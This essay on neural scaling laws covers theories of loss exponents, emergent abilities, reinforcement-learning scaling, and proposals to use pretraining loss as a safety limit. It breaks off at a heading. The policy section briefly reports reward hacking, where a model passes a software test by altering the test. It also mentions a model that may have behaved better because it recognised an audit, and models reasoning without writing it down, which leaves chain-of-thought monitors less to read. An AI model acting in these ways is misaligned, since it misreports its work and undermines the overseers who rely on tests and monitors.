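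The experiments were small, with a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read passages of more than 100,000. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlations followed a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so if the theory is right, the exponent should change once models have enough data to use longer contexts. The rescaled curves also leave out the floor on the loss, so they can't hold indefinitely.

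Explanations based on the statistics of text leave open why text has those statistics. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) gives part of an answer. It starts from Zipf's law, that a word's frequency is roughly a power of its rank, and derives a power law for how vocabulary grows in longer texts. With further assumptions, it then derives a power law for how much information a passage contains, and from that, neural scaling. Cagnetta and colleagues consider the paper's model of text highly stylised and doubt how well it captures long-range connections.

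### Where each theory expects the law to stop

Only Cagnetta and colleagues have calculated an exponent for models trained on real text and found that it closely matches the measured one. Sharma and Kaplan's independent measurement gave a loose lower bound on the exponent. Michaud and colleagues took the exponent from the models' losses and then looked for skills that matched it. Maloney and colleagues explain how an exponent could arise but do not predict one for a particular language model. All the theories allow for a floor below which loss cannot fall, but they differ on what else could end the power law.

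| Theory | What would end or change the power law, apart from the floor |
|---|---|
| Data surface (Sharma and Kaplan) | The data run out, or further progress requires features outside the original surface |
| Spectrum (Maloney and colleagues) | The model or dataset outgrows the number of hidden patterns |
| Skills (Michaud and colleagues) | The skills run out, or the frequencies of the rarer ones stop following a power law |
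| Superposition | The model becomes wide enough to represent the features without overlap |
| Text statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | The usable context reaches the longest passage the model can read, or the correlations change at longer distances |

Some of these limits follow from a theory's assumptions, not from its proposers' tests. Sharma and Kaplan did test a related prediction, that the power law should last much longer when the dimension is higher. They found this in the teacher experiments, where they had to choose an artificial floor because the data had none.

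A developer can't yet use the table to decide how large a model to train. Nobody has counted the hidden patterns or skills in the text of the web. Correlations at longer distances are easier to measure, so the text-statistics theory offers the best chance of predicting a change in the data law. But the scaling bet depends mainly on the compute law. The compute exponent depends on both the size and data exponents, and Cagnetta and colleagues predict only the data exponent.

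## Whether lower loss means greater ability

The third premise of the scaling bet is that a lower loss brings abilities people value. This requires loss to predict scores on tests such as exams and programming problems, and those scores to predict useful work. The 2020 laws describe only the relation between compute and loss.

### Sudden gains in test scores

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, wrote in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) that researchers could forecast a larger model's loss but not its particular abilities. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent and the full model 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination was risky because predictable loss gives companies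 a reason to pay for the next model, but nobody knows what that model will be able to do, including what harm it could help with, until someone has trained and tested it.

Later that year Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, collected more cases in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models". They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

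In 2023 three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer is n tokens long and the model's average loss on those tokens is L, the probability that the model produces exactly that answer is

e^(−n × L).

The table shows the result for an answer of 10 tokens, all equally hard to predict.

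| Loss per token | Probability of each token | Probability that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 90% |

Going from the first row to the second nearly halves the loss but adds only 3 percentage points to the score, while a reduction of 0.04 nats at the bottom of the table adds 30 points. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the sudden gains on BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores rose gradually with model size.

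This explains many of the jumps, but it helps less with forecasting. Someone who asks for a sum wants every digit right, so the strict score is often the relevant one. The formula also magnifies errors. For a 100-token answer, an error of 0.02 nats per token changes the predicted chance of success by a factor of e², or about 7. In the 2020 experiments, retraining a model from a different random start changed its overall loss by about 0.02 nats per token. The logarithm of the probability is easier to extrapolate because it equals −n × L. OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate to forecast GPT-4's programming scores.

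Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a better model raises the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of a tempting wrong one from 0.25 to 0.45. Its loss on the right option falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but it now picks the wrong answer.

### How often scores follow a predictable law

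In their 2025 paper "Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks", Lourie, Hu and Cho took existing results for 46 tests on a series of language models and checked whether performance improved along a simple, predictable line as the loss fell. It did on 18 tests, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could also alter the pattern completely.

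The share may well be higher for today's models. The largest model in the data had about 7 billion parameters, and a small model may only be guessing on a hard test, even as its loss falls. Gadre and colleagues, who had trained the models, accurately forecast the average error across 17 tests on which even a small model did better than chance. Averages are easier to predict because jumps and dips on individual tests partly cancel. But a developer who wants to know whether the next model could help someone make a weapon needs a forecast for that ability rather than an average.

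### What reinforcement learning changed

In pretraining, every token counts towards the loss, whether or not it matters to anyone. Reinforcement learning instead rewards success at whole tasks. If a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem in 5 attempts out of 100, reinforcement learning might raise that to 80 without teaching the model many new facts. But a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

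OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so it can't reflect any of the resulting improvement.

Andy Jones's 2021 experiments with the board game Hex had already shown that performance in reinforcement learning can improve regularly with compute. In Hex, two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained programs through self-play on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Until play became perfect, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. At that rate, a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about 70 per cent of games. Each increase in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold, so Jones could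 use small boards to predict results on larger ones. A program trained with ten times as much compute could also play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move.

Hex is an unusually convenient case because every game has a clear winner and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of the right strength. Few of the tasks that companies want language models to do have both features.

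Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that reinforcement learning on language models scales like pretraining, and he compared its development to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Companies began with a narrow set of tasks, such as mathematics contests, then added code and are now adding many others. He expects training on a wide range of tasks to produce general ability, as pretraining on a wide range of text did.

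Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that the returns on reinforcement learning are poor. He compared two charts of scores on the AIME mathematics contest that OpenAI published with o1. In one, about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from roughly 33 to 66 per cent. In the other, letting the finished model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised it from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Ord inferred that going from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much compute. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much.

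The early gains still required little extra compute because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9 per cent to the total compute used for training. Once the two stages are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025 and that other companies were close to it.

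Ord's cost arithmetic is sound, but his million-fold estimate is much less certain. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so he had to infer the scale, and most of his evidence came from one mathematics contest. He then used rough estimates from other research to convert the gains into generations of GPT.

A controlled study from the same month gives a better picture of the curve. In "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs", Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers. The pass rate R on new problems followed an S-shaped curve:

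R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half followed the prediction closely.

An invented example shows how Amodei and Ord could both be right. In it, the pass rate starts at 20 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent, and B equals 1.

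| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | |
| 1 | 40% | 16 points |
| 10 | 56% | 16 points |
| 100 | 60% | 3 points |

Someone who stopped measuring at 10 would see the steady gain per tenfold increase that Amodei describes, but the next tenfold increase would add almost nothing. Ord also thought the straight lines were probably the middle of an S-curve.

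Khatri and colleagues found, however, that some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only made training more efficient. A much larger pretrained model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with about a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning. Better pretraining can therefore make reinforcement learning more productive, a benefit that supports the scaling bet but that the loss figure alone doesn't show.

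### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss record and scores on a capability index in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). The index is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. The figures below are from Kaplan's post, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

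| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

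The losses are comparable only within each company, because the tokenizers and test texts differ.

The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points above the first. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises by 22 points while the loss barely changes. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Small differences on the index may mean little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If Anthropic's version of the index is similarly uncertain, the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 could be noise, but the larger gaps are less likely to be.

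The same table supports the third premise. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, so comparing them is fairer than comparing GPT-4.5 with o3. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index is 10 points higher. Among Anthropic's latest models, the index also rises as the loss falls. So a lower loss seems to bring greater ability when the later training is similar, but companies change that training from one model to the next.

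Kaplan's comparisons are not controlled experiments. Reasoning models also use more computation to answer, and Ord found that this extra computation accounted for most of the first reasoning models' improvement. Someone who cares about the price of each answer might therefore value o1's lead over GPT-4o less than the index scores suggest.

The timing of progress also points to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. A 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, finds that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have gone through the same change as OpenAI after a delay, whereas many people attribute its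 acceleration to AI coding agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved at an unchanged loss, which shows that later training was already helping Anthropic by February 2025, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

The amount of ability gained from a given drop in loss may also be changing. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but according to 机器之心, the capability index has not accelerated by nearly as much.

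### From test scores to useful work

In the February interview, Amodei distinguished several claims about programming that people often confuse. One is that a model writes 90 per cent of the lines of code. Another is that it does 90 per cent of the whole job, which includes setting up systems, testing features and writing memos. The first was already true at Anthropic, and he called it a very weak criterion.

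Patel said he couldn't see the wave of new software you would expect if programmers had become far more productive. Amodei said that adoption takes time. A large company may need legal approval, new security permissions and changes to old software before it can use a new tool, even if individual developers start at once. Patel was not persuaded. An AI system can read a company's files in minutes, and every copy of a tested model is the same, so an AI system should be easier to bring in than a new employee. If companies still prefer to hire people, the models may lack something the tests don't measure.

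Both explanations are probably partly right. The growth in Anthropic's revenue shows that the models do some work that customers value. But the tests may overstate how well the models do other work, because reinforcement learning and testing are both easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Amodei's remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on others, and that he was almost certain this would be enough.

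### Loss as a basis for limits on development

How well loss tracks ability became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record and proposed using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and would not go past a limit until researchers had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

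Pachocki's case is that pretraining is the main source of surprising new abilities, and that later methods mostly draw out what is already there. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the levels of loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, that he connects with particular abilities:

- **About 0.99 (GPT-3.5):** fluent conversation
- **About 0.91 (GPT-4):** effective step-by-step reasoning, which made the later reasoning models possible
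- **Below 0.8:** major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics
- **About 0.76:** solutions to a series of long-open mathematical problems

He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. That is a strong argument for using loss, because nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't thought of. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it stays informative after models get full marks on ordinary tests.

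The success of reasoning models fits this view. o1 and o3 may have shown how much ability was already available at a loss of about 0.90, and Khatri and colleagues' larger model had a higher ceiling. But the list describes what OpenAI found after training each model. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Even if loss could not have fallen more than slightly below GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have made almost all of its progress between the two models.

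Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure with almost no sacrifice. For example, a company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and report a worse loss without weakening the finished model. It could also train with a different objective, or neglect the format of the test text. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, but to get a worse score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors.

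Others had raised similar problems as soon as Pachocki's post came out. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees that a company could easily game it on purpose. A loss limit is therefore more useful when companies want to cooperate, or when outside evaluators can inspect the training, than when companies enforce it on themselves.

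Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards small models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. If a task rewards the wrong thing, such as passing a software test by altering the test, intensive training strengthens the bad behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

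He also compared four models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the models with stronger pretraining did better:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. The comparison varies the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test his claim that more reinforcement learning is dangerous.

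There is a serious risk on the other side too. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. He expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. They may, but a better monitor still can't read reasoning that a model never writes down, so Pachocki's concern is at least as well founded as Kaplan's third objection.

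Kaplan and McCandlish consider loss more informative than the compute used in a single training run, the measure used in current laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, often much less, because training methods had improved quickly. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

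Companies could still work on better training methods under a limit on finished models, however those models are measured. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also raised this problem. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues for capping companies' compute instead, because progress in methods would otherwise build up during the wait and appear all at once when it ended.

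Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and also tracking the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. This is closer to Pachocki's proposal than the three objections suggest, because Pachocki had never asked for limits based on loss alone. The proposals differ mainly in which measure would trigger a halt. Pachocki's measure would trigger one before reinforcement learning, when nobody yet knows what the model can do, while Kaplan's additional measures would trigger one afterwards, when the model already has the abilities.

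## How far a fitted trend can be extrapolated

The second premise of the scaling bet is that the laws hold well beyond the measured range. In his June 2025 talk, Kaplan gave the usual reason for believing this. By 2019 his group had followed the trends over many orders of magnitude in compute, data and model size. He said that a relation that has held over such a range is "probably going to continue to be true for a long time further".

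The width of the range matters because quite different formulas can agree over a narrow one. Take two invented laws, with C as a multiple of the compute in the smallest run:

L = 1.7 + C^−0.15 and L = 2.7 × C^−0.05.

| C | Loss with a floor at 1.7 | Loss without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.91 |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.83 | 1.35 |

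Over the first tenfold increase in compute, the two laws' predictions differ by at most 0.01 nats. In the 2020 experiments, a different random start changed the loss by about twice that, so a researcher with runs only in this range couldn't tell which law was right. At a million times the compute, the second law predicts a loss of 1.35, which is impossible if the first is true.

Measurements over a wider range would settle the question. Suppose the law with the floor is true, and someone draws a straight line on log-log axes through the losses at C = 1 and C = 100 million. At C = 10,000 the line gives a loss of 2.18, but the measured loss would be 1.95. That gap is more than ten times the random variation, so the line must be wrong. Kaplan's inference is reasonable insofar as data spanning eight powers of ten can rule out many formulas that data spanning one or two can't, but such data can't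 rule out a law that stays straight for eight powers of ten and bends in the ninth.

A crude estimate of how much further a law will hold assumes that it holds over some unknown total range and that the measurements are equally likely to end anywhere in that range. If the law has held over n powers of ten, the chance that it holds for at least m more is then n/(n + m). The 2020 compute law had held over eight powers of ten, so its chance is 80 per cent for two more and 50 per cent for eight more. The data law had held over little more than two, so its chance of lasting another two is only about 50 per cent. Researchers know more than this calculation assumes, for example that the loss on text has a floor. Still, it shows that OpenAI took a much smaller risk with GPT-3 than the believer in Patel's imaginary debate, who expected the trend to continue for eight more powers of ten.

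### Criticism of power-law fits

Statisticians were warning about power laws long before language models. "Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" (2009), by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, re-examined 24 datasets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, including city populations and solar flare intensities. It firmly ruled out a power law for seven of them. For most of the others, another curve, such as a log-normal, was also plausible. Only the word frequencies in English text gave convincing support for a power law.

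Their paper is about distributions, meaning how often values of each size occur. For a loss curve, the experimenter chooses the compute and measures the loss, so the paper's statistical tests don't carry over directly. Its general advice still applies, which is that a straight line on log-log axes is weak evidence by itself and a researcher should compare the power law with specific alternatives. Kaplan and colleagues compared their power law with logarithms and other curves, but the most important alternative turned out to be a power law with a floor.

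"Critical Truths About Power Laws" (Stumpf and Porter, 2012) proposes a rule of thumb that a candidate power law should look straight over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes, and ideally have a mechanism that explains it. The 2020 compute law passes on the horizontal axis but fails on the vertical one, because the loss falls by a factor of only 2.5 over eight powers of ten in compute. At an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold fall in loss would take 10^40 times the compute, so no experiment could meet the rule on that axis. The rule is meant to stop people mistaking a gentle curve for a straight line, which is a real danger with exponents this small.

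"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (2022), by Caballero and colleagues, describes curves that are straight in stretches with bends between them. With one bend, the formula is

L = E + b × C^(−c₀) × [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f).

When C is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When C is far above d, the bracket contributes a factor of (C/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Caballero and colleagues found that this form extrapolated better than simpler ones on many vision and language tasks. But each bend adds three constants, so the formula can fit almost anything. It also can't be used to predict a sharp bend beyond the data. If f is 0.2, the bracket differs from 1 by only 0.00001 when C is a tenth of d, which is too little for any training run to reveal the coming bend.

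In "The Wall Confronting Large Language Models" (2025), the physicists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi accept the trend but argue that its exponents are so small that making these models as reliable as science requires would take an infeasible amount of resources. A simulation that averages random samples has an exponent of 0.5, so cutting its error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples. With an exponent of 0.1, the same improvement takes ten billion times the input.

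The arithmetic is a fair warning about raw prediction error, but a finished system's reliability also depends on later training and on checking its answers. Useful accuracy has risen far faster than the loss has fallen. According to figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss only 23 per cent below that of GPT-3.5, a model no mathematician would have relied on.

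### Predictions outside the fitted range

Accurate forecasts are the best reply to the statistical objections. The trend line OpenAI fitted in 2020 came within 2 per cent of GPT-3's loss, and the company later forecast GPT-4's loss accurately by extrapolating over a factor of 10,000 in compute.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" (2024) describes a third case. Meta fitted scaling laws to training runs of at most 10^22 operations and used them to plan one of 3.8 × 10^25, nearly 4,000 times as large. From the fits, it calculated an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and it trained a model with 405 billion. Meta also forecast the model's score on a set of school science questions by predicting how much probability the model would give the right answers, then converting that into a score. The forecast was slightly too low.

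These successes are good evidence that a careful team can extrapolate its own curve by three or four powers of ten. Such extrapolations probably fail more often than the published record suggests, because companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed. Each team also fitted its law to its own data and methods shortly before the large run, and nobody has shown that a law fitted in 2020 correctly predicts the loss of a model trained in 2026.

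GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, lowered the loss on OpenAI's code by less than the old exponent of 0.05 would predict. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on how OpenAI built the model, quotes a description of each whole version number as a 100-fold increase, which makes half a version about tenfold. At the old exponent, ten times the compute should lower the loss by 11 per cent. The loss fell by 4 per cent, from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.876 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have forecast exactly that. The old exponent came from web text and a formula without a floor, so there was no good reason to expect it to hold for code at this scale.

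### Trends over time

In his 2025 talk, Kaplan compared scaling laws to long-run trends such as GDP growth, which he considers reliable guides to the future. But a scaling law relates loss to compute, so how the loss changes over time depends on how much compute people buy and how they use it. If the exponent is 0.05 and compute grows fourfold each year, the loss falls by about 7 per cent a year. If spending stops growing, the loss stops falling, even though the scaling law still holds.

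OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018), by Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported a time trend that clearly failed to hold. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold, and they saw reasons to think the trend could continue for a while. The largest run on their chart was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017, at roughly 2,000 petaflop-days. By May 2020, when the GPT-3 paper came out, the trend implied a run more than 500 times as large. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

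The trend could not have lasted much longer. If it had continued until late 2026, the largest run would have taken about 7 × 10^12 petaflop-days. At GPT-3's estimated cost per operation, it would have cost about $10 quadrillion. Even if computing had become a hundred times cheaper, the run would have cost about as much as the world produces in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has instead grown about fourfold a year, doubling every six months. This slowdown did not affect the loss laws, which do not depend on how quickly training compute grows.

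METR's trend in task length is the most closely watched time trend. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and test each model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. This means the model fails at about half of the tasks that take a person that long, though it may need much less time to do them.

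The original estimate was that horizons double every seven months. An analysis of METR's later update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025, the slower rate gives a horizon of about 16 hours after one year, and the faster rate gives 52 hours. After two years, the forecasts are 52 and about 560 hours.

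METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double seems fairly solid, even if its estimates of the horizons themselves aren't. METR treats the average time of the people who succeed at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people could change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that changes all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the rate, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

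Extending the trend line is also becoming difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A test of long tasks needs people to attempt them, but nobody had succeeded at some of METR's tasks, so the researchers had to estimate how long those tasks would take a person.

Measuring a trend over time, even accurately, doesn't explain what causes it. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a forum discussion, one commenter calls arguments from trend lines circular: "the trend continued because the trend continued". A steady line can be a series of S-shaped curves, each from a new method that takes over as the last one levels off. The line then continues only if someone finds the next method in time. The faster task-length trend began in about 2024, around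 the time companies greatly increased reinforcement learning. If that increase caused the acceleration, part of the gain was one-off, because reinforcement learning can grow from a tiny share of the compute to a large one only once.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

In November 2024, several news organisations reported problems with the scaling of pretraining. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and some employees doubted that it was reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar problems. OpenAI released Orion three months later as GPT-4.5.

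Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that spring to start his own company, had done as much as anyone to spread the belief in scaling, but he now agreed with the sceptics. He told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and that researchers had moved on from the 2010s' age of scaling and were back in an age of discovery. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would unquestionably end, because the supply of text was not growing along with computing power. He compared data to fossil fuel, since there is only one internet to draw it from.

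In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever revised his dates for the age of scaling, saying it had run from 2020 to 2025. He said the field was returning to research, this time with big computers, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what the models could do.

The reports were largely right about OpenAI's pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of the company's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. But AI progress did not slow. Epoch AI finds that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It found no acceleration on one measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because companies had not trained their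 models for such restricted conditions.

Pretraining then recovered too. Mowshowitz says it began improving at OpenAI with GPT-5.3, in early 2026. Raschka, who had argued in 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", took OpenAI's loss record as confirmation. His claim fits 2026 much better than it fits OpenAI's previous two years.

In his argument about data, Sutskever also assumed that a fixed supply of text has a fixed value. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much public datasets and public training methods had each improved between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models using combinations of data and methods from different years, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made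 training 44 times as efficient, which is a factor of about 1.9 a year. The runs used at most 10^19 operations, so the relative contributions may be quite different for frontier models. Even so, researchers evidently got far more out of the same internet by collecting and filtering its text better.

Sutskever was closer to right about the need for research. If the 2026 recovery came from new methods, using the old methods with more processors would not have produced it.

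### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's record on 22 November 2026. It covers 13 models that METR could place on a timeline, all tested on the same held-out code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased model from November, which has the lowest loss, at 0.732, compared with 0.761 for the released GPT-6.2 Astra.

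The exact ratio is uncertain because few of the models came out after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

Forecasts from this record depend almost entirely on which line one extends. Pachocki expects further new abilities when the loss falls to about 0.70. Getting there from the unreleased model's 0.732 would take about 11 weeks at the new rate and about 17 months at the old one. The new line also can't continue for long, because it would reach a loss of zero in the summer of 2031, which is impossible for text that is at all unpredictable.

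Anthropic's record gives a useful comparison, although its losses come from different text. These are some of the figures from Kaplan's post, as reported by 机器之心:

| Date | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
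| August 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.238 |
| September 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.231 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the company's best unreleased model, about twice as fast. But METR fitted only released models for OpenAI. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, is at 0.237, so the acceleration is smaller if unreleased models are excluded. Comparing these two periods could also miss a sudden drop that came with Mythos Preview, because the drop would be counted in the earlier period. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The contrast is partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

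### Rival explanations for the break

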